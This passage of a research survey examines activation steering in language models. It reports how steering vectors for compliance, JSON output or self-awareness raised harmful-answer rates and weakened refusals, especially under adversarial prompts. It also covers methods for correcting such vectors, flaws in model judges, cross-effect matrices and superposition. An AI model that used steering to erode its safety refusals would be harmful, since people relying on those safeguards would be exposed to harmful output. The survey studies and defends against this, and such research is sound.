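The JSON results are more informative, because the format of an answer has no obvious connection with whether to give it. In Llama 2, the JSON vector reduced refusals more than the compliance vector did, possibly because JSON starts with a bracket rather than the apology that usually starts a refusal. In the earlier KL measurements, both vectors changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens, which normally determine whether it refuses or answers.

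On a different set of 400 harmful requests, the compliance vector raised Llama 3's harmful-answer rate from 2 to 38.5 percent, and the JSON vector raised Llama 2's from 0 to 11.5 percent. Under one kind of adversarial prompt, Llama 2's rate was 77 percent without steering, 95 percent with the compliance vector and about 89 percent with the JSON vector. *Steering Externalities* also reports increases under two other kinds of adversarial prompt, but from only 50 requests. The JSON vector's increases of 4 and 6 points under those prompts amount to two and three answers.

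In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) extended the question to a range of behaviours and to six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Their difference-in-means vectors represented traits such as self-awareness, openness, sycophancy and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. None targeted refusal. In the most striking case, the self-awareness vector raised the harmful-answer rate of Qwen2.5 14B from 4 percent to 42 percent. When steering was combined with adversarial prompts, the rate was 80 percent.

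That case is far from typical. Across all vectors and strengths, steering changed the rate on plain harmful requests by an average of 1.5 to 4.2 points, counting rises and falls alike, depending on the model. Under two kinds of adversarial prompt, the average change ranged from 1.4 to 20.6 points. The largest individual changes were a rise of 57 points and a fall of 50.

The falls matter for interpretation, because steering could make these models look safer as well as less safe. Li and colleagues also measured false refusals for two contrasting vectors in the Qwen models. The self-awareness vector, which increased harmful answers, reduced false refusals. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights reduced harmful answers but sharply increased false refusals. Judged on harmful requests alone, a vector for a prejudiced attitude would pass as a safety improvement. (The next section takes up whether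 a vector's similarity to the model's refusal direction predicts these changes.)

Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more susceptible. Within the Qwen series, the 3-billion-parameter model changed least under adversarial prompts, but the 32-billion one changed less than the 14-billion one in one of the two tests. They used the same multipliers in every model, but the relative dose may still have differed, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from stronger steering.

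### Steering during training

Off-target effects on refusal can also be beneficial, as with preventative steering, which applies the vector for an unwanted trait only during training. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested its effect on refusals in three models, using vectors for hallucination and sycophancy. The table gives harmful-answer rates on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, after training without steering and with the strongest steering.

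| Harmful-answer rate (%) | Hallucination data, no steering | Hallucination data, steered | Sycophancy data, no steering | Sycophancy data, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0 | 22.0 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3 | 4.4 | 20 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2 | 6.3 | 48 | 48 |

With the hallucination data, steering greatly improved safety in all three models but was much less successful at reducing hallucination. The strongest setting left Llama's hallucination score at 94.6 percent and the Qwen models' at 77.3 and 70.0 percent. Tang and colleagues conclude that the vector acts more strongly on refusal than on hallucination. However, the two scores aren't directly comparable, and a real change may not show up in a trait score near 100.

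The models trained without steering are also a low baseline. Training on the hallucination data seems to have damaged refusals badly by itself, so steering may mainly have prevented that damage. These figures show that steering made training on bad data less harmful, but Tang and colleagues did not report harmful-answer rates for the original models, so the figures don't show whether training with steering left the models safer than they were before.

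The sycophancy results depend on the model and the benchmark. In Llama, harmful answers on HarmBench rose by 46 percent in relative terms, but the reported percentages all fit a test of 159 requests, which would mean an increase from 13 harmful answers to 19. That difference could easily be chance. The evidence is clearer in the larger Qwen model, where compliance with unsafe prompts from XSTest rose from 42 to 59 percent, although HarmBench showed no change and StrongREJECT showed a small improvement.

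MMLU accuracy varied by no more than 2.1 points within any series of steering strengths, and coherence held steady or rose slightly, so neither measure would have revealed these changes. Each result comes from a single training run without a confidence interval, so the small changes are unreliable, but the large ones, of 39 to 85 points, are much harder to dismiss.

### Correcting a vector that weakens refusal

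If different parts of a vector weaken refusal and produce the target behaviour, it should be possible to remove the first and keep the second. *Steering Externalities* tested a simple way of doing this in Llama 3, adding harmful requests paired with refusals to the examples used to build the compliance vector. On plain requests, the rate of harmful answers fell from 36 percent with the original vector to 5 percent with the new one, compared with 4 percent without steering. Under adversarial prompts, it fell from 93 to 76 percent, close to the 73 percent without steering. The new vector kept some of the intended gain, as the model refused 1 percent of harmless requests, compared with 2 percent without steering.

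A developer may prefer to repair a vector that already exists. Li and colleagues subtracted the component along the model's known refusal direction from each of their vectors, but this reduced the vectors' average effect on harmful-answer rates by only 11 to 25 percent. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, instead learn which direction to take out. Their corrected vector is

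v* = v − (v·r) r

where r is a direction of length 1. They search for the r that best satisfies three conditions at once:

- On harmful requests, refusal words should stay at least as likely as in the unsteered model.
- On prompts about the target behaviour, the predictions should stay close to those under the original vector, as measured by KL divergence.
- On harmless requests, refusal words should not become more likely than in the unsteered model.

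Vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness were tested on plain harmful requests and six kinds of adversarial prompt. The table gives the average harmful-answer rate over all of these at a steering coefficient of 1.

| Average harmful-answer rate (%) | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
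| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Corrected vector | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

The correction also lowered the rates in the worst individual cases. In Llama, the worst rate fell from 51.2 percent with the original vector to 8.3 percent with the correction. The correction also generalized to three kinds of adversarial prompt that were not used to find r.

The corrected vector mostly preserved the target effect. Li and Kasneci had a model grade free answers for the target behaviour and compared the changes produced by the corrected and original vectors. On average, the corrected vector kept 105 percent of the effect in the smaller Qwen model, 113 percent in Llama and 88 percent in the larger Qwen model, where positive steering kept only about 75 percent. The rate of false refusals barely changed on ordinary instructions. It was at most 3.2 points above the unsteered level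 on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Some of the conditions were dropped for the corrigibility vector in Llama to see what each one contributed. All figures are changes from the unsteered model.

| Vector | Harmful answers (points) | Target behaviour (scale of 0 to 10) | False refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +18.4 | +1.68 | −1.8 |
| Corrected | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
| No limit on false refusals | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
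| No limit on false refusals or on loss of target effect | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

The model in the last row has the best safety figure but is useless. It refuses over half of the harmless requests it would otherwise have answered, and steering moved the target behaviour in the opposite direction to the one intended.

These results are good evidence that the safety loss from a steering vector can often be removed, but weaker evidence that the corrected vector is specific. In both Qwen models, the corrected vector pushed harmful answers well below the unsteered level, because the search rewards extra refusal of harmful requests without limit. At a coefficient of −1.5 in the smaller Qwen model, under one kind of adversarial prompt, the original vector lowered the harmful-answer rate by 17 points and the corrected vector lowered it by 40. Few developers would object to fewer harmful answers,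 but the correction more than doubled the off-target effect on refusal. Li and Kasneci also chose the three behaviours for their main tests because they respond most reliably to steering, and vectors for less tractable behaviours may be harder to correct.

### Relevance and coherence

Refusal tests measure whether a model answers, but not how good its answers are. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) graded the answers of Llama 3.1 8B when steered towards 50 target behaviours, from writing in capitals to speaking like a pirate or like Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 on the target trait, on relevance to the question and on coherence. They compared steering with prompting the same Llama model and a GPT-4 model to adopt a persona.

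Average relevance was 44.0 under steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. Coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Bas and Novak interpret the low relevance as steered models drifting from the question to the steered behaviour. A pirate persona may cause digression under either method, but models prompted to act as pirates digressed far less than steered ones.

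These averages cover all trials, with coefficients from 1 to 20, so they don't show how steering performs at a well-chosen coefficient. As the coefficient rose, relevance and coherence fell steadily, approaching zero at the top of the range, while the trait score peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then declined. The averages therefore depend on how many coefficients too high to be useful the experimenter includes. A more useful comparison would be relevance at the coefficient where the trait score peaks, or where steering matches the prompt's trait score.

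The damage also varied with the target. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 on the trait itself and prompting the same model scored 87.9. For public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change a disposition but can't supply the facts a model needs to imitate Marie Curie convincingly. They acknowledge that layer 15, the only one they tried, may also suit some behaviours better than others.

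### Stereotypes and toxicity

A steered model can get a better score for unwanted content without producing less of it. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop study of steering against social bias, found that steering suppressed stereotyped output in pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated output in fine-tuned ones. According to the study, aggregate scores hide this difference.

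In an invented example, a model completes sentences about social groups, and each completion is stereotyped, contrary to the stereotype, or unrelated to the sentence. The bias score is the share of related completions that are stereotyped.

| Share of completions (%) | Stereotyped | Contrary | Unrelated | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 50 | 30 | 20 | 63 |
| Vector D | 42 | 38 | 20 | 53 |
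| Vector E | 50 | 45 | 5 | 53 |

Both vectors reduce the bias score by ten points, but only D makes the model produce fewer stereotypes. E replaces unrelated completions with contrary ones, which might be welcome for other reasons but isn't the drop in stereotypes that the score seems to indicate. Publishing the shares of stereotypical, contrary and unrelated completions would be enough to tell the vectors apart.

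*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* suggests that fine-tuning confines a model's activations to fewer directions, so unrelated behaviours overlap more and a steering vector can't easily change one without changing others. This is still a hypothesis, but it matters because most deployed models are fine-tuned.

Toxicity scores have a similar weakness. A classifier trained to detect insults and threats will usually give a low score to a refusal, an off-topic answer or a string of repeated words. Studies that report a fall in toxicity therefore also need to report a relevance or coherence score. The refusal studies above can't substitute for toxicity scores, because they measured whether models assisted with harmful requests, and a model can become rude or contemptuous without doing that.

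### What model judges get wrong

Nearly all the figures in this section come from automatic judges, either language models given written instructions or smaller trained classifiers. Researchers use them because people can't read tens of thousands of answers, but the judges' errors can be as large as the effects under study.

*Steering Externalities* reports refusal rates from two judges that differ widely for Llama 3. According to the main classifier, the unsteered model refused 25 percent of harmful requests, and the compliance vector reduced this to 11 percent. According to a second judge, built for that benchmark, the figures were 86 and 30 percent, a drop of 56 points rather than 14. The second result is more plausible, since the same unsteered model gave harmful answers to only 2 percent of requests on the other benchmark. If it is right, the first judge missed about seven in ten of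 the unsteered model's refusals. For Llama 2, the two judges differed by only about 5 points.

A judge's errors would do less damage if they were the same with and without steering. Let p be the true refusal rate, s the share of refusals that the judge recognises and f the share of other answers that it wrongly labels as refusals. The measured rate is

m = sp + f(1 − p)

If a model refuses 10 percent of prompts, and the judge recognises 90 percent of those refusals but mislabels 2 percent of the other answers as refusals, the measured refusal rate is 10.8 percent. If steering then makes the model hesitant and apologetic without making it refuse more, and the judge mislabels 12 percent of the other answers, the measured rate nearly doubles to 19.8 percent.

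Researchers should therefore test a judge on steered answers as well as unsteered ones. People should label a sample from each steering condition without knowing which answers came from which condition, and the researchers should report the judge's agreement with them separately for each condition. Luo and colleagues checked their judge against human labels and found it too inaccurate for the comparison they had planned. Tang and colleagues spot-checked labels by hand, which can catch gross errors but doesn't give an error rate.

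Judges can also reward the wrong quality. Bas and Novak warn that theirs may score an exaggerated version of a trait higher than a subtle one, because exaggeration is easier to detect. Language models used as judges also often give longer answers higher scores. The compassion steering mentioned earlier lengthened answers by about 640 tokens, so a judge that added 2 points on a 100-point scale for every extra 100 tokens would score those answers almost 13 points higher for length alone.

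*Steering Externalities* compares answers to 100 harmless requests with those of a reference model, using win rates adjusted for length. The compliance vector raised Llama 2's win rate from 0.31 to 4.67 percent and Llama 3's from 2.51 to 2.79 percent. The paper reports an improvement in quality for every model tested, but the difference for Llama 3 is equivalent to less than a third of one answer out of 100.

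Broken text is the hardest output to handle because it may have no correct score. Bas and Novak left out refusals, along with answers for which the judge gave too little probability to any number. If strong steering produces more of these excluded answers than prompting does, the average for steering is calculated from its better output. Suppose a judge scores 80 of 100 answers on a scale of 0 to 100, with an average of 60, and fails to score the rest. The average for all 100 could be anywhere from 48 to 68. A paper can report that range, or at least the number of missing scores, for each condition.

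Li and colleagues had their judge label answers as safe, harmful or incomprehensible. Without the third label, steering that damages a model can appear to make it safer. Suppose an unsteered model refuses 80 percent of harmful requests and answers the other 20 percent harmfully. After steering, it refuses 60 percent, answers 10 percent harmfully and produces gibberish for 30 percent. The harmful-answer rate has halved, even though the model refuses less often.

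## Measuring every behaviour against every other

Tests of refusal, toxicity or mathematics find only the off-target effects that researchers thought to look for. Ong and colleagues searched more widely by steering about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and measuring the effect of each on 67 behaviours, from asking clarifying questions to writing unit tests. They put the results for each of three models in a cross-effect matrix, a table with a row for every steered behaviour and a column for every measured one.

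### How one entry is made

Ong and colleagues used Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters and a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion. They built each steering vector by difference in means, from about 50 pairs of prompts that expressed or suppressed the behaviour, and added every vector at the same layer within a model. They gave a vector a row only if it reliably moved its own behaviour in the right direction. Behaviours whose vectors failed this test still have columns, since other vectors may affect them.

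For each vector, they looked for the widest range of coefficients that kept the text coherent, allowing at most a 20 percent rise in perplexity under the unsteered model and capping repetition. They then took five evenly spaced coefficients from that range and sampled four answers to each of 96 prompts at each coefficient. The prompts came in equal numbers from six sets: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. This variety matters because a model can't show more empathy or write more tests unless the prompt calls for it.

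Each model produced about 128,000 answers, 20 for every combination of the 67 vectors and 96 prompts. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

To see how these scores become one entry, suppose the steered behaviour is initiative and the measured one is giving examples. On one prompt, the scores (all numbers here are invented) average as follows:

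| Coefficient | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for giving examples | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

The slope of the best-fitting line is the sum of each coefficient times its score, divided by the sum of the squared coefficients:

slope = (−4.0 − 2.1 + 0 + 2.3 + 5.0) / (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) = 0.12

Suppose three other prompts give slopes of 0.02, 0.08 and −0.02. The matrix entry is the average slope over all four prompts, 0.05. Multiplying it by the width of the coefficient range, 4, gives a total change of 0.20 points between the strongest negative and strongest positive steering. Steering at full strength in one direction would change the score by only about half as much compared with no steering.

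A t-test then asks whether the average slope could plausibly be zero. The four slopes have a standard deviation of 0.062, so

t = 0.05 / (0.062 / √4) ≈ 1.6

which is well within what chance produces. With the same average and spread over all 96 prompts, t would be about 7.9, and chance would no longer be a serious explanation.

Each matrix involves over 3,000 tests, so some entries will pass by chance. Even if steering had no off-target effects, a p-value threshold of 0.05 would flag about 170 of the 3,432 entries tested in each Gemma model. Ong and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks all the p-values and sets a stricter threshold so that, on average, no more than 5 percent of the flagged entries are false positives.

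### How common the effects are

| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours steered successfully | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Entries with a significant effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median size of a significant effect (points) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Size exceeded by the largest tenth (points) | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

A typical vector therefore changed between 22 and 33 behaviours besides its own, but the number varied widely between vectors. In the smaller Gemma model, steering for initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering for detecting harmful intent affected 9. The largest single effect in that model came from a vector for explaining policies clearly, which raised the initiative score by 1.09 points.

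Half of the significant effects are smaller than a quarter of a point over the whole range of coefficients, and many of those would be hard for a reader to notice. Still, they don't look like noise. When Ong and colleagues built each matrix twice, using a separate half of the prompts each time, the entries of the two versions had a rank correlation between 0.73 and 0.86.

Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual coefficient. This is the main evidence that the effects come from what the vectors represent and not from disturbance in general, but it is limited because the control covered only six entries with one random seed. A single random direction visibly changed the stories in Jung and colleagues' experiment, so a larger set of controls, including label-shuffled vectors, would have justified the extra computation.

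### One pattern behind most of the variance

The thousands of entries mostly follow one pattern, which accounts for about 64 percent of the variance in every model. It runs from initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching at one end to minimal answers and punchy copy at the other. Ong and colleagues call it elaboration against terseness. Each entry can be predicted by multiplying two numbers, one for how far the vector pushes the model towards elaboration and one for how strongly the behaviour responds to that push.

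A standard way to count the patterns in a matrix is

N = 1 / Σ sₖ²

where sₖ is the share of the variance that belongs to pattern k. Five equal patterns give N = 5. If one pattern has 64 percent, N can't exceed 1/0.64², or 2.4, and the measured values were about 2.3. Some behaviours simply move more than others, which inflates the leading pattern. After Ong and colleagues put all the behaviours on the same scale, N was between 4.6 and 4.9, compared with 23 to 26 for matrices with shuffled entries. That is still very few patterns for 67 behaviours.

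However, the dominant pattern is a poor guide to individual effects. For about half of the significant effects, it accounts for less than half of the effect's size. It explains safety effects especially poorly in the two Gemma models, where it accounts for only a little over 40 percent of the combined squared size of the significant effects on four core safety behaviours. A developer who checked only whether answers had become longer would miss many of the other changes.

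### Is the judge seeing length?

A sceptic would say that steering makes answers longer and that the judge gives longer answers higher marks for nearly everything. Ong and colleagues ran several checks on this:

- They scored unsteered answers on the same 67 behaviours. The leading pattern there explained only 9 to 10 percent of the variance, so the judge does not treat the behaviours as one quality.
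- They predicted each entry from how much the vector changes answer length and how much the measured behaviour's score depends on length. This explained between 11 and 19 percent of the variance.
- They subtracted the usual effect of length from every score and rebuilt the matrices. The dominant pattern remained, with a slightly larger share than before.
- They checked for behaviours that exclude each other by definition, since raising one would automatically lower the other. Such pairs were no more common among the significant effects than elsewhere.
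- They had a model from another family rescore part of the data. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first judge's.

These checks make a pure length bias unlikely, but they don't rule out some influence of length. A vector's place on the elaboration pattern correlates at 0.93 or more with how much it lengthens answers. Ong and colleagues take this to mean that the vectors add content, which makes answers longer. The correction for length also relies on how the judge treats unsteered answers, so it wouldn't remove a bias that appears only in answers longer than the model normally writes.

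Agreement between two judges doesn't show that either is right. One of the researchers rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores. The rank correlation between the researcher's ratings and the judge's scores reached the required 0.70 for four behaviours, including empathy and detecting harmful intent, and was as low as 0.30 for the others. The broad structure of the matrices is therefore better supported than any particular entry.

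### When A raises B and B lowers A

In the smaller Gemma model, steering for thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering for uncertainty disclosure makes it less thorough. A thorough answer includes caveats, while a model steered to disclose uncertainty may end its answer early. This explanation is a guess, but each effect is significant on its own.

Such reversals are fairly common. Among the pairs of behaviours that significantly affect each other, 18 to 26 percent have opposite signs. Nearly all of these pairs in the Gemma models, and 46 of 53 in Qwen, passed a stricter test that required both signs to be right.

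Reversals are a problem for predicting off-target effects from the cosine similarity of two steering vectors, because cosine similarity is the same in both directions. If steering A changes B by +0.3 and steering B changes A by −0.2, a symmetric score must give the same prediction for both effects. The best single prediction is 0.05, which is off by 0.25 in each case and has the wrong sign for the effect of B on A.

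A small invented model shows where the asymmetry can come from. Let the thoroughness vector be (1, 0) and the uncertainty vector (0, 1), so their cosine is zero. Suppose the later layers turn an activation (x, y) into behaviour as follows:

thoroughness = x − 0.2y
uncertainty disclosure = 0.3x + y

Each vector raises its own behaviour by 1. The thoroughness vector also raises uncertainty disclosure by 0.3, and the uncertainty vector lowers thoroughness by 0.2. The cosine between two steering vectors contains no information about the combination of activations that a behaviour depends on, which differs from the direction that produces the behaviour.

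In the real matrices, cosine explained 6 percent of the variance in the smaller Gemma model, 1 percent in the larger one and 19 percent in Qwen. The best of several refined versions reached 23 percent, but Ong and colleagues could choose it only after seeing the results. Raj found a similarly weak rank correlation of 0.29 between cosine and the effect of one behaviour's vector on another behaviour.

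Asymmetry can't fully explain why cosine between steering vectors did so poorly. By Ong and colleagues' figures, a symmetric score can't capture 35 to 41 percent of each matrix's total squared size, and some of that is noise. The comparison is rough, but a good symmetric score should have done far better than cosine did, so cosine seems to be a poor measure even of the symmetric part.

Cosine similarity predicts off-target effects much better in a simpler setting. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, edited the embedding of a single word, the vector that represents it before the first layer. For instance, they moved "winter" towards "beautiful", then asked the model whether it associated winter more with "kind" or "cruel". The edit shifted the model's answer towards "kind". Across 28 scales of this sort, the off-target effect rose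 in proportion to the cosine between the edited scale and the tested one, reaching about 10 percentage points for the most similar pairs in the smallest of three Gemma 3 models. But a forced choice between two opposites is a much more direct measure than a judge's score for initiative in a long answer, so the result may not carry over to steering in the middle layers.

### Does overlap with refusal give a warning?

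Developers would especially like to know in advance whether a vector will weaken refusals. Evidence conflicts on whether a strongly negative cosine between the vector and a refusal direction predicts this, though the cosine takes little compute to check.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li and colleagues compared nine vectors per model. They measured each vector's cosine with the model's refusal direction and the rate at which harmful answers increased as the multiplier went from −1.5 to 1.5. On plain harmful requests, the correlation between these two measures was between −0.78 and −0.96 in all six models. The models became safer with vectors that pointed along the refusal direction and less safe with vectors that pointed against it. Under one kind of adversarial prompt, the correlation disappeared in the smallest model but stayed strong in the other five.

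Ong and colleagues used their matrices to check whether vectors with a higher cosine to the refusal vector raise refusal more, as they should if the heuristic works. The correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 in the three models. None of these differs reliably from zero, but the upper limits of the confidence intervals are 0.06, 0.15 and 0.19, which rule out the moderate positive correlation that a safety check would need.

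Both studies include Qwen2.5 7B, so the choice of model can't fully explain the conflict. But they measured rather different things:

| | Li and colleagues | Ong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction built from | Harmful and harmless instructions | Prompts that express or suppress strict refusal |
| Outcome | Share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer | How strictly the answer refuses, scored by a judge |
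| Test prompts | Harmful requests | 96 prompts, 16 of them borderline-harmful |
| Vectors per model | 9 | 46 to 51 |
| Steered layer in Qwen2.5 7B | 19 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Correlation in Qwen2.5 7B | −0.96 with harmful answers | −0.11 with refusal |

The test prompts may matter most, because five of Ong and colleagues' six prompt sets contain little to refuse. A vector that shifted refusal by a full point on the borderline-harmful prompts and not at all on the rest would have an average effect of only 0.17 points. Small unrelated changes on the other 80 prompts, such as extra caveats about code, could easily hide the relationship Li and colleagues saw.

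The two refusal directions may also differ, so a vector could overlap with one and not the other. The direction built from harmful and harmless instructions represents, at least in part, whether the model recognises harm, while the one built from strict and lenient prompts represents how it responds.

However, with only nine vectors, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of −0.78 runs from about −0.95 to −0.24. The vectors also represented traits prominent in alignment research, so the relationship may not hold for behaviours such as thoroughness or commenting code.

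A follow-up by Li and colleagues suggests that overlap with the refusal direction is more useful for predicting the effect on harmful answers than for explaining it. When they removed the refusal component from each vector, making its cosine with that direction zero, most of the effect remained. They suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers rebuild the component. The two studies agree on the practical point that a vector with a cosine of zero can still weaken refusals. A vector is therefore worth testing even when its cosine with a direction built from harmful and harmless instructions is near zero, and worth testing more carefully when that cosine is strongly negative.

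A fairly small experiment could settle the rest of the disagreement. It would involve computing the cosines between Ong and colleagues' vectors and both kinds of refusal direction, and measuring harmful-answer rates on the same harmful requests.

### Forecasting an effect without steering

Measuring a full matrix takes a lot of computation, so Ong and colleagues tried to predict its entries from the unsteered model. Their method treats the steered and the measured behaviour differently, and can therefore predict asymmetric effects. It has four steps:

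1. Collect between about 1,300 and 2,000 ordinary answers from the unsteered model. Record the activations at the layer where steering would happen and at a layer four or five further on, and have the judge score each answer on all 67 behaviours.
2. For each behaviour j, fit a linear probe rⱼ, a set of weights that predicts the behaviour's score from the later activation.
3. Fit a propagation map W, a matrix that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
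4. To forecast the effect of vector vᵢ on behaviour j, pass the vector through the map and apply the probe:

forecast = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

A positive result predicts that steering will raise the behaviour, and a negative result predicts that it will lower it. The map can reverse this prediction. For instance, let v be (1, 0) and the probe (−1, 2). Applying the probe directly to v gives −1, which predicts a fall. If the map first turns v into (0.5, 0.4), the result is −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, which predicts a rise.

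To test the method, Ong and colleagues held out each steered behaviour in turn and compared the predicted ranking of effects with the measured one. They limited the main test to the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could recognise reliably in unsteered text.

| Average rank correlation with measured effects | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
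| Cosine after equalising the variation in all directions | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without the map | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with the map | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the effects of the most similar measured vector | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The full method beats the alternatives that need no measured effects but is far below the noise limit. Copying from a similar vector does better, but it requires an already measured matrix. On all 67 behaviours, the full method's correlations fall to between 0.22 and 0.30.

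The headline result is that, among the tenth of effects the method predicts to be largest, it gets the sign right in 68, 78 and 71 percent of cases. Always guessing the more common sign would be right in 50 to 58 percent. But plain cosine is right in 66, 75 and 67 percent of cases in its own top tenth, and none of the differences was statistically significant in a matched comparison. The probes have a clearer advantage in coverage, because a probe can be fitted for a behaviour that nobody has managed to steer, whereas cosine needs a steering vector for both behaviours.

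The method is worse at finding the largest effects. Of the five behaviours it ranks as most affected by a vector, between 25 and 34 percent are among the largest tenth of effects. Picking the behaviours that change most under other vectors raises this to between 42 and 54 percent, because how much a behaviour changes depends mostly on the behaviour itself. A developer with some earlier measurements could therefore use them to choose which behaviours to test, and use the forecast to guess the direction of each change.

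The forecast also uses some steering data. Ong and colleagues chose how strongly to smooth the map's fit using the measured effects of the behaviours that were not held out. With a fixed amount of smoothing, the correlations in the two Gemma models fall from 0.35 and 0.39 to 0.27 and 0.33. Results for a new model with no measured effects will probably be closer to the lower figures.

### Superposition as an explanation

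Why should a vector for one behaviour affect so many others? A popular hypothesis is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The features' directions can't then all be perpendicular. As *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains, activating one feature with strength a makes another appear active in proportion to

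a (fᵢ · fⱼ)

where fᵢ and fⱼ are the two features' directions. Three features in a plane, for example, can be at best 120 degrees apart. If their directions have length 1, activating one by 1 changes the reading of each of the others by −0.5.

In normal use this interference may do little harm, because few features are active at once. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that an attacker can craft inputs that activate features in combinations natural data never produces. Steering might have a similar effect by pushing one feature far beyond its usual strength. If two features have a cosine of 0.05, one at its normal level adds 5 percent of that level to the other's reading, and raising it to ten times that level increases the addition to 50 percent of the normal level.

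There are at least two rival explanations. One is that the steering vector captures more than the target. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that a direction built from limited examples may include other factors that occur alongside the target, such as the "A" and "B" answer letters in multiple-choice data. The other is that features overlap because their meanings are related, which *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls structural interference. Kozlowski and colleagues found that the overlaps between their 28 scales closely matched the correlations in human ratings of the same words. When they applied a transformation designed to separate such directions, the match between the model's word scores and the human ratings fell by about 20 percent, so removing the overlap also removed some of the meaning.

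The cross-effect matrices fit these rival explanations at least as well as they fit accidental overlap. Crowding thousands of unrelated features together should produce many small, unrelated effects, but Ong and colleagues found about five patterns, one of them easy to interpret. The interference formula is also symmetric, so on its own it can't explain why steering toward thoroughness raises uncertainty disclosure while steering toward uncertainty disclosure lowers thoroughness. Supporters of the accidental overlap hypothesis would have to attribute these reversals to the later layers.

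Small artificial networks would allow a cleaner test. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes how researchers control superposition in such networks by changing how often each feature is active during training. An experimenter could train several of these networks on statistically independent features, steer along each feature's known direction, and measure the effect on all the others. Because the features are independent and their directions known, neither related meanings nor impure vectors could explain any off-target effects. If the effects still grew with superposition and disappeared when every feature's direction was perpendicular to the others, superposition would be sufficient to cause them.

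That would not show that it causes them in language models. A more direct test would compare models of different widths trained on the same data, using the same behaviours and relative dose. Accidental overlap should shrink as the number of dimensions grows, but the overlap between thoroughness and giving examples should remain.

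## How steering varies from one input to the next

Every entry in a cross-effect matrix is an average over prompts, and so are most of the target scores in steering papers. An average can look good even when the vector fails on many inputs. Suppose an honesty vector raises the honesty score of six test questions by 1.0 each and lowers that of four others by 0.5. The mean change is

(6 × 1.0 − 4 × 0.5) / 10 = +0.4

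although 40 percent of the questions moved the wrong way. A vector that raised all ten scores by 0.4 would have the same mean and be far more dependable.

### The slope for a single input

Per-input steerability is the slope of the target score against the steering coefficient, fitted separately for each input. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, made it the basis of the first detailed study of this problem. They used questions with two possible answers and scored each one by

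m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

where y⁺ is the answer that shows the target behaviour and y⁻ is the other answer. They steered at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. An input with a negative slope is anti-steerable. The mean of the individual slopes equals the slope of the mean score, so a line fitted only to averages gives the right centre but no information about the spread.

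Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used a simpler test. They call an input anti-steerable if m is lower at a coefficient of 1 than without steering. The two definitions can disagree, as in this invented case:

| Coefficient | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score m | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

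On this input, the slope is +0.5, but the score at a coefficient of 1 is 0.2 below the unsteered score. Subtracting the vector suppresses the behaviour, but adding the vector doesn't increase it.

*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) uses "anti-steerable" in yet another sense, to describe the roughly one-quarter of prompts whose scores barely changed at ordinary steering strengths. A coefficient of 8 changed the scores of nearly all these prompts, but often made the text incoherent or irrelevant.

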